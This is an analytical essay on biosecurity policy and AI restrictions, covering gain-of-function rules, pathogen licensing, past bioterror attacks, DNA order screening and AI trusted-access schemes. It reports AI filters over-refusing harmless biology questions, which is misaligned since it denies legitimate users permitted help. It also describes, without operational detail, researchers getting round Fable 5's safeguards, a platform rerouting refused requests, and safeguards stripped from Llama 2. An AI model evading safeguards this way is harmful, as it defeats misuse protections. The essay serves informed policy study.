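Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had meanwhile agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2013 the US health department began reviewing such experiments before paying for them. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) describes what he considers the review's most important condition, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. It allowed scientists to create a virus only if that virus might also arise in nature. Studying a virus that would never arise naturally protects nobody, and such a virus could start an outbreak only through the laboratory that made it.

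Accidents in 2014 made that danger more vivid. Federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic germs until somebody had measured the risks and compared safer methods. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such research was safe and essential, and that its benefits are hard to weigh in advance because its results are often unexpected. That October the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air.

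The pause was a response to accidents. A scientist who makes a virus that could escape is endangering people himself, like the man with an atomic bomb in his garage, so stopping him doesn't burden him for someone else's crime. The objection that restrictions burden innocent people applies more directly to withholding a paper from publication, because the harm depends on what a reader does with it. The American government dropped that restriction within months, but its limits on the experiments lasted and grew.

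The health department lifted its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review policy. Over the next seven years it reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, paid for only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet when researchers surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said their institutions did work that might create such germs. Epstein thinks either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the research it was meant to cover. A May 2024 policy still required that the benefits justify the risk of a pandemic but dropped the No Blue Sky principle, which Epstein considers a mistake.

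In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work of this kind and promised stricter rules. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said at the signing that such research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might cause one by accident. In September the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without any new rules. The United States Government (2026) issued them in July 2026, in a policy that replaced the one from 2024.

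The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research meets the definition if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, and the result could seriously damage society. If a project might meet this definition, an independent body has to review it, normally within 90 days, and can recommend funding only if it concludes that the project doesn't meet the definition. The policy also bans funding for biology in foreign countries "of concern". The American Society for Microbiology (2026) complains that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work is ambiguous. Since a violation can cost a scientist or a university up to five years of federal funding for biology, cautious people will probably avoid work that the policy allows.

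The policy mostly withholds federal funding rather than banning the research, though the effect may be much the same for a university that depends on federal grants. A private laboratory that takes no federal money may continue. The policy "strongly" encourages such laboratories to adopt similar checks, and states that stopping them would require a new law. The rule therefore binds the scientists whom the government already supervises most closely. It also exempts purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Yet *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the five suspicious biology cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 concerned researchers who wanted its model's help with gain-of-function work.

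As of early December 2026, the change is incomplete. Federal agencies have until mid-January to issue their own guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until they do and the review body is running.

### Licensing people and laboratories

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a company that supplied researchers. The company became suspicious when he called to complain about the delay, and police found the vials unopened in his car. It was legal for him to own the bacteria, but prosecutors could charge him with wire fraud because he had lied about having a laboratory.

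Congress reacted in 1996 with a law that led to the select agent rules, which *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes in detail. Select agents are germs and toxins that the government lists as severe threats to people, animals or crops. At first, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received them. Since 2002, anyone who keeps them must register, accept inspections and give access only to people who have a legitimate need and have passed a federal background check. The law excludes whole categories of people, including anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, and most nationals of countries that the government says support terrorism. Hunt would call this acting on type-risk, since nobody has to show that a particular applicant is dangerous.

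The burden falls on a small profession instead of the public. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 institutions were registered in 2024 and 8,902 people had current background checks. The programme denied access to 18 people that year and received no reports of theft. Both totals were higher at the end of 2012, at more than 400 institutions and 13,171 people. Some laboratories may have given up the work because of the rules, but the totals alone can't show that.

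Dias and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how much the rules hindered research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002, leaving out those the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the totals with the research funding recorded in two databases. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not on the list.

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
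|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 |

By this measure, the cost of an anthrax paper rose to almost six times what it had been, and the cost of an Ebola paper more than doubled. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, which select agent rules can't explain. If the same general rise affected all three, something specific to the listed germs made anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

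The rules were probably only part of the reason output per dollar fell. Morse notes that the study did not allow for a shift towards costlier work, such as animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Funding also jumped after the 2001 attacks, and researchers who suddenly receive a lot of money may spend much of it on buildings and equipment before they publish more. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he has some reason to look for other explanations, but these are good ones. After the rules took effect, researchers published many more papers a year on the two germs and more institutions took part, although international collaboration on anthrax declined.

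Scientists' accounts suggest that the burden is real but tolerable. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20 per cent said the rules affected their collaborations. Yet in a later survey 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. People who had left the field in frustration may not have been surveyed.

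Casadevall and Relman (2010) make the more serious criticism that the list may leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics, because it hinders vaccine research and the sharing of samples. The rules also cover laboratory stocks, while many of the listed germs exist in nature. In response to complaints that it treated very different germs alike, the government ordered in 2010 that only the most dangerous ones be kept under the strictest security. Officials chose 13. This is another use of the sliding threshold, which reduces the burden while keeping the licence.

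### A sect that failed and a scientist who had access

The defence of restriction assumes that some people want to kill on a huge scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, shows that such people exist. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the sect should hasten the apocalypse. Its inner circle is one of the clearest historical examples of what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, though its members expected to survive.

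From 1990 the sect Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo. It had millions of dollars to spend, and the man in charge of the work had done doctoral studies in virology. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the attacks nevertheless seem to have harmed nobody, including members who exposed themselves by accident. He thinks the sect most likely never had a harmful strain of either bacterium, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it even if it had. Asahara, the sect's leader, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The sect turned to chemistry instead, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological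 Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Critics of restriction can fairly say that if a group as rich and determined as Aum failed this badly, a lone amateur with a chatbot is unlikely to do better. Defenders can answer that a more careful group would get right what the sect bungled. Bleek attributes much of the failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working in a laboratory. Aum's failure is still good evidence for the critics if that skill comes only with practice, but it is less reassuring if an AI model can supply some of it. The case can't settle which is true, because nobody in the sect had such a model.

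Milder measures might have hindered Aum. The sect chose not to order germs from legitimate collections, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace them. Even people who wanted to end the world had reason to avoid a register like Mill's, because they had further attacks to carry out and didn't want the police to find them first. The authorities also had cause to act against the sect itself, and better police work might have stopped it without restricting anybody else. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul substance coming from one of the sect's buildings, and the police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

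Letters containing anthrax, mailed to American news offices and two senators in the autumn of 2001, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports a scientific committee's finding that the laboratory evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from. The committee thought the science was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but weaker than the FBI had said, according to the Associated Press (2011).

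If the FBI was right about Ivins, the deadliest known attack of this kind came from someone every licensing scheme would want to admit. Federal background checks for access to select agents began only after the attack, and they mainly look for things such as a criminal record, so a respected scientist without one would pass. The government has since required laboratories with the most dangerous germs to keep assessing their staff and to train them to report worrying behaviour. But the research boom that followed the letters also led more institutions to work with live germs, which probably gave more people the kind of access Ivins had. Trusted access to AI may keep out most strangers, but it has the same weakness, because it gives the strongest tools to experts, who need the least help to misuse them.

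The investigation also showed why investigators need a register of the laboratories that hold a pathogen. The FBI's list of laboratories with the strain used in the letters was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had not sent or received it since 1997 had never had to register. In 2002, Congress required laboratories to register if they possessed the strain, even if they had never transferred it.

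### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If nothing looks wrong, they ship the order, and the customer may never notice the check. Otherwise, they can ask for an explanation before deciding whether to ship it. Quick could have asked any number of questions about saponin without triggering such a check, because it applies only to attempts to buy something dangerous.

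Screening DNA orders works no matter where the customer got the idea. A filter on a hosted AI model does nothing about open-weight models, but someone who gets instructions from either may still need to buy DNA. Critics of AI restrictions can therefore point to screening as a less burdensome way to stop some of the same attacks. It cannot stop all of them, since an attacker might not need to order DNA. It also works poorly while it is voluntary, because a buyer whom one company turns away can try another that doesn't check.

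As of mid-2026, no country yet had a law requiring DNA makers to screen, according to the newsletter *The Counterfactual*. An American framework from 2024 had come closest, by requiring researchers with federal grants to buy from companies that declared they were screening. An executive order in May 2025 halted it, and the government had not replaced it. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would have the Commerce Department require companies to screen both orders and customers. The bill went to a committee, and as of April the American Institute of Physics's tracker listed no further action.

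The proposal has unusually broad support. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes that many leading American companies already meet such standards. In June the heads of the largest AI companies joined biologists, former officials and AI sceptics in backing an open letter for compulsory screening and record-keeping, according to HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026). The AI companies stand to benefit, since a reliable check on DNA orders would ease some of the pressure to restrict their own models. They are also right that it would burden far fewer people than a filter on questions about biology. It is odd that Quick faces the stricter filter while DNA screening remains optional.

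### What a few cases can show

Bleek counts only two known attempts by anyone other than a government to make and spread anthrax or another germ as an aerosol: Aum's and the 2001 letters. They show that a well-funded group can want mass casualties and, if the FBI is right about the letters, that an authorised scientist can turn to murder. But two cases give us almost no basis for estimating how often either will happen again. Other failed attempts may also have gone unnoticed, as Aum's did for years.

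After these attacks, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. None happened, and people who made such predictions should have become less confident. But three decades without such an attack are only weak evidence that the danger is small. If the chance of a catastrophic biological attack had been 2 per cent each year since 1995, the world would have had about a 53 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. If the yearly chance had been 0.1 per cent, that figure would have been 97 per cent. The absence of an attack therefore favours the lower yearly chance by less than two to one.

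A year without thefts is weak evidence that the select agent rules work, because there would also be no thefts if nobody were trying to steal the agents. Germany passed no new biosecurity laws after 2001. It relied on safety rules that have required licences for work with dangerous germs since 1900, and it has had no catastrophe. This counts a little against the need for the American approach, but attacks are so rare that two countries with very different risks would probably have had the same record.

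Nearly all these years also came before AI models could give useful help with laboratory work. If the main obstacle was a shortage of people with both the skill and the wish to kill, a model that spread the skill would make the past a poor guide. The past is a better guide than this timing suggests if the obstacle was something a model can't provide, such as hands-on laboratory practice.

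## Records of AI restrictions in use

Biological attacks are too rare to show whether a restriction prevents them. AI models often refuse requests, though, and by late 2026 tests and company disclosures had begun to show which users the restrictions burden and which they catch. Most of the figures come from the companies that impose the restrictions, and they provide much more information about innocent users than about dangerous ones.

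### One refused question

In a small comparison, Constantinides and Joshua Quick put the question about saponin to two Anthropic models and to four open-weight models near the top of a public ranking. Each model could search for and read scientific papers, and had to write up its findings. Some models answered twice, at different "effort" settings, which control how much a model reasons. Quick wrote the question and graded the answers.

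| Model | Grade at maximum effort | Grade at high effort | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 85% | 75% | $0.99 and $0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 85% | 60% | $0.05 and $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 75% | 70% | $0.36 and $0.30 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (open-weight) | Not available | 70% | $0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not run | 75% | $2.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not run | Refused | $0.02 |

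The grades are too rough to rank the models. Raising the effort setting improved DeepSeek's grade by 25 points, while only 10 points separate the best open-weight answers from Opus 5's. Quick was the only grader, and the write-up does not mention hiding the models' names from him. Each model had one attempt at each setting.

The refusal might not happen again either. Constantinides and Quick describe the sensitivity of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, as erratic. In one week, an Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "k-mer", a basic term for a short stretch of genetic sequence, but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

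Even so, an attacker could have got a good answer elsewhere for five cents, without removing a model's safeguards. That may not hold for more dangerous questions, which Constantinides and Quick did not ask and which open-weight models might answer badly or refuse.

### How often the filters misfire

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with much broader filters. In a test on seconds0.pages.dev, the model's filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, or 36 per cent, while the older Opus 4.8 answered them all. The filter blocked every high-school biology question but only 73 per cent of those on virology, presumably the subject it was meant to restrict. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

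In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that about 5 per cent of ordinary requests set off a safeguard. He defended the filters on the grounds that blocked requests go to an older Opus model, so users still get the best answer that was available before Fable. Without them, he argued, the public would have had Opus for everything. Anthropic similarly says that it would otherwise have had to hold Fable back for weeks or months.

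This is a good reply to anyone who says the filter took something away. It is less comforting to biologists, whose tools stayed the same while everyone else's improved. It also doesn't cover Quick's case, since Opus 5.5 gave him no answer.

Anthropic retrained the biology filter in August and released Fable 5.1, with further changes, in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the biology filter now fires 85 per cent less often on harmless medical questions and elementary biology than it did at Fable 5's launch. People programming with the model can expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Requests for professional life-sciences research still go to an Opus model.

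These figures are reductions, which are hard to interpret without a starting rate. If the original filter stopped 20 in every 100 harmless medical questions, the new one stops three. If it stopped two in every 100, the new one stops fewer than one in 300. Part of the improvement in cybersecurity comes from a change of policy, because Anthropic now lets Fable look for flaws in software, which it used to block. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter is still more likely to fire than Opus 5's, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

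Anthropic's own test results give a rough estimate of how much its safeguards reduce a model's usefulness to programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks for AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, scored 55.8 per cent. Some of that gap may be due to chance, but the rest is lost performance for people doing ordinary programming.

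### Screening 100 million people

When misusers are rare, even a very accurate filter flags mostly innocent people, as with software that scans for illegal images. In a hypothetical example, a model has 100 million users, 10 of whom want to misuse it. A filter that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or some 11,000 for each misuser it catches. To flag more misusers than innocent people, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than nine users.

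Appeals help a great deal if people use them. The table assumes that a human reviewer clears 90 per cent of the innocent people who appeal.

| What happens after the flag | Innocent people still blocked | Misusers still blocked | Innocent people per misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal exists | 100,000 | 9 | 11,100 |
| Everyone appeals, and no misuser succeeds | 10,000 | 9 | 1,100 |
| Only half of the innocent people appeal | 55,000 | 9 | 6,100 |
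| Everyone appeals, and three misusers succeed | 10,000 | 6 | 1,700 |

If each appeal took 15 minutes, 100,000 appeals would take 25,000 hours, a year's work for about 14 people, which a company with 100 million customers could afford. Deciding what the reviewer should look at is harder. A question about cell membranes reads the same whoever asks it, so the reviewer would need to know who the user is and what the answer is for. Some innocent people would rather go without the answer than disclose that.

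The example also makes the filter look better than it is, because it counts people, whereas a real filter screens requests. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, someone who makes 1,000 harmless requests a year has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the mistakes are independent. In practice, the mistakes affect some users much more than others, which an average rate for all users would not show. The launch test of Fable 5 suggests that a philosopher might never have triggered the filter, while a biology teacher would have triggered it constantly.

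Whether 11,000 mistaken flags per misuser is tolerable depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a slightly worse answer from an older model, stopping nine misusers causes 100,000 small annoyances. The same filter would be indefensible if the company closed every flagged account or reported every flagged user to the police, because consequences that serious require an investigation of the particular user.

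### Five cases that Anthropic investigated

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what such investigations found between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it concerns hacking, fraud, weapons and surveillance, but five cases involve biology. Anthropic believes that no company had previously published evidence that its products might have been misused for biological weapons.

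One case began in May 2026, when the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus, which causes a painful mosquito-borne disease, spread more easily and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised its users' locations, and its developers had built a system to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

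A second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on the stronger models limited this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged had given mainly clerical help. In a third case, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about the genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

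The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes such as developing new painkillers. The filter let nearly all of this work through by design, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. One of the researchers told Claude to be vague about the identity of certain proteins in progress reports for a national research programme.

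Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It established that users had evaded its ban on access from certain countries, and it closed the accounts in the toxin cases for that reason. Its other concerns are suspicions, since a scientist may hide a toxin's name from a rival as well as from an inspector. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, and chose caution because missing a real threat could be so serious. Anthropic also withheld the names of the countries, institutions and biological agents to protect people who may be innocent, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

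Scientists may sometimes not know that their work is for weapons. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Even a filter that could read users' intentions would have let those researchers through.

The five were working scientists, several with state support, and they pose a different danger from the lone mass murderer whom defenders of restriction usually describe. The cases also give mixed evidence on whether filters work. The bird flu researcher had to use much weaker models, as the filter's designers intended, while the platform's users switched to another company, and either outcome could be typical.

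### Misuse that nobody detects

Anthropic's five cases don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and a company can report only what it finds. A short list could mean that few people misuse the model or that most who do avoid detection. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a harmful purpose are probably not very sophisticated, so the most capable misusers are the most likely to be missing from the record. The record also excludes anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

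Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts. Even in this targeted search, most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have served harmful ends. This is closer to a count, but it covers only users whom investigators could already connect to such institutions.

A company could learn more by having its staff pose as attackers. If its systems detected 80 of 100 attempts, it would know that it misses about a fifth of attempts of that kind. It still wouldn't know how many real attackers there are or whether they behave like its staff.

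Detecting misuse also requires keeping records, which burdens honest users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on condition that it could keep customers' data for 30 days, a rule similar to Mill's register of poisons, and businesses complained. Since September it has let eligible business customers use Fable without any retention while it builds a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud service. By default, the customer will do any human review of those records. This is better for confidential work, but a dishonest customer can't be relied on to review its own records, and the platform in the chikungunya case used a no-retention service to hide what its users were asking.

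### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government restricted two AI models because of what someone might do with them. Anthropic released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Commerce Department's letter barring access by foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everybody.

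The company argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the marginal risk, meaning the danger beyond what existing tools already made possible, was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing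 an analysis of Amazon's research. According to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that practically nobody in his industry thought the order had a factual basis.

Officials had some reason to worry. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could use. Someone had also found a bypass within three days of the launch, and nobody could know at once whether it was minor. A short suspension while experts checked would have been easy to defend, but this one lasted 18 days, and the government never published its evidence.

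On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, first to a small group of trusted American organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 officially approved customers at the administration's request. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI did not want such a process to become the norm and expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

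Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing who got the newest models company by company, with no law or oversight behind them. Her objection would apply even to a restriction that worked, whereas Stamos thought this one was pointless. An executive order signed earlier in June had set up a review of advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it described participation as voluntary, and officials had not finished designing the review.

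*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic admitted that the filter also interrupts harmless programming more often, so users were still inconvenienced after the suspension ended. In September, Anthropic allowed everyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, which was most of what had alarmed the government in June, but not to write code that exploits them.

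### Who gets trusted access

Anthropic concluded from the five biology cases that no filter can separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer such capabilities is to vet the users. OpenAI has also moved toward vetting users.

OpenAI's most generous scheme is Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected teams free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says that qualified teams anywhere in the world may apply. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that screen DNA orders. OpenAI has also given access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines, and to selected public health and biodefence teams in the American and allied governments.

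OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* is for projects that defend against disease, such as detecting outbreaks early or developing treatments. It invites applications from universities, charities, bodies linked to government and small or medium-sized companies. Applicants must describe their team, plans, budget and security, and OpenAI gives priority to those with a clear plan for sharing their results. Biologists whose work has no obvious defensive use are unlikely to get in, as are companies that want to keep their findings private. They can still ask for ordinary access to GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI grants after reviewing the organisation.

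A separate tier unlocks biology in OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, an organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The organisation must also declare that it has ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person in charge of them. These conditions address the danger from insiders, such as Bruce Ivins if the FBI was right about him, better than a criminal record check would. They also suit a large university or drug company much better than a four-person start-up or an independent researcher, who has no organisation to name.

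Quick works at a university, so he could probably qualify. But the university would first have to describe his research, accept OpenAI's terms and agree to cover certain losses if anyone misused its access. That is a lot of work for one question about how a soap-like compound bursts a cell, though the same work would serve all the questions its biologists ask.

Anthropic's equivalents are its Life Sciences and Cyber Verification Programs. Biologists waited longest, as Anthropic was still enrolling the first participants in the life sciences programme in August, two months after Fable's launch. In September, only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since widened both programmes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

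Cybersecurity schemes seem somewhat easier to join. Anthropic's scheme gives defenders versions of its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. This matters to people who test networks by attacking them, because Fable passes that work to an Opus model. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The blogger George Liu, who had enrolled in OpenAI's scheme, described applying to Anthropic's in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Mythos remains harder to get, and people have to sign up on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* page to learn whether their organisation might be eligible.

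People whom these schemes turn away have little recourse. OpenAI tells unsuccessful applicants to Rosalind Biodefense that it cannot give detailed reasons, although they may revise and resubmit the proposal. The biology tier's terms allow OpenAI to suspend or end an organisation's access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and they set out no appeal. A company has good reasons to keep the power to cut off a dangerous customer at once, but much less reason to refuse a review afterwards, which on the earlier arithmetic would require few resources.

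Vetting would not necessarily have kept out the scientists in Anthropic's five cases. Most had the credentials that these schemes ask for, but their country disqualified them. Users can also share a vetted account, in the same way that the reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. But with vetting, Anthropic would have known from the start which institution a user worked for, and in the chikungunya case the military institute was one of the main reasons investigators looked further.

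## Where each side of the AI debate draws the line

Vetting schemes distinguish between people, while other proposals distinguish between capabilities, harmful acts or ways of releasing a model. Their supporters often fail to address one another's arguments because they are worried about different dangers.

### The case for limiting capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, base their argument on what they call the misuse chain. Someone who wants to do harm needs capabilities, which include ordinary things such as chemical ingredients as well as AI. They then misuse them, people are hurt, and society responds. Companies and governments can intervene at any stage. For example, a company can filter its model's output, a social network can remove a fake video, and a court can punish whoever made it.

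Anderljung and Hazell think that intervening late is usually more precise, because by then there is evidence of what the person made and how they used it. Someone who asks how to hack a network may be a criminal or may be paid to protect it, and the AI company often cannot tell which. They would therefore limit a capability when later measures are not enough, the possible harm is large, and some available restriction would reduce misuse much more than legitimate use.

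They weigh a restriction's benefits against its drawbacks by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is, in effect, the share of the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the share of the benefit that it destroys. Their product is the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost, so a product above 1 is a gain, leaving aside the cost of running the restriction.

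Suppose, with invented figures, that legitimate use of a model is worth £1 billion a year and misuse does £100 million of harm, a value ratio of 0.1. A filter that prevents 60 per cent of the harm and loses 2 per cent of the benefit has a targetedness ratio of 30. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3, because the filter prevents £60 million of harm and loses £20 million of benefit. Someone who weighs only consequences would approve of the filter, but Michael Huemer might not, because he wants the benefit to be many times the harm when a restriction overrides a right.

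In 2021, two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules, and set it to seek them. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Because a chemical attack is hard to defend against and could kill many people, Anderljung and Hazell would keep such programs on company servers, filter out the most toxic results and let approved researchers apply for them. They are much more doubtful about filtering out fraudulent emails, because a model cannot easily distinguish them from honest marketing messages. Instead, they would log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them.

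A developer that publishes a model's weights can't log how other people use the model, and this is central to the case against publishing them. Harris (2023), a former Meta employee who calls open-weight models "unsecured", adds in *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* that a criminal who runs a model himself can produce as much with it as his hardware allows. One of Harris's students needed only 15 minutes to install a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safeguards, and it then gave compelling but not fully coherent answers about making a bomb. This shows how easily people can get round safeguards, but not that the instructions would have worked or were better than what a search engine would have found.

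Harris wanted a pause on new releases until removing a model's safeguards cost about as much as training a similar model. Because removing safeguards is so much cheaper than training a leading model, the pause would be close to a ban on open models at the frontier. But he does not think every open model is a threat, and would let developers release any they can show nobody could misuse.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reach a similar view from a national security perspective. They worry that rogue groups could more easily cause a catastrophe if AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists were widely available. They propose keeping such capabilities from these groups, as governments have long tried to do with uranium and nerve agents, by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models. They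 would limit the spread of a capability if it could cause a catastrophe and helps attackers more than defenders. The second condition matters because even a very dangerous capability can make everyone safer if defenders gain more from it.

### The case for openness

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal to license the most powerful models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will be harmless, just as nobody can make a pen that cannot write a blackmail note. The only way to prevent misuse would be to stop people from using the full model directly. But some people inside the companies would still have full access, as would anyone who stole the weights or could afford to train their own model. If AI became as powerful as its makers expect, these people would have far more power than everyone else, and the public would have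 no comparable means of defending itself.

Howard would regulate the use of models instead of their development. He would hold people responsible for harm they do with a model, but normally not the maker of a general-purpose tool. He would also secure the places where harm becomes physical, such as chemical laboratories. He concedes that making every desktop DNA printer safe would be a big job, but considers it smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers.

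"Use" here includes both a hospital's use of a diagnostic system, which a regulator can inspect before any patient relies on it, and a murderer's private use of a model, which the regulator can only punish afterwards. Howard's rule is therefore much stronger for medicine and banking than for the apocalyptic residual, who don't care about punishment. Against them, his case rests almost entirely on secured laboratories and better-equipped defenders.

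In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience, which tries to reduce the damage AI can do no matter who has it, over nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation depends on everything going right at a few points, and fails badly if somebody leaks a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one. Relying on a few models also means that one flaw can affect everybody, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

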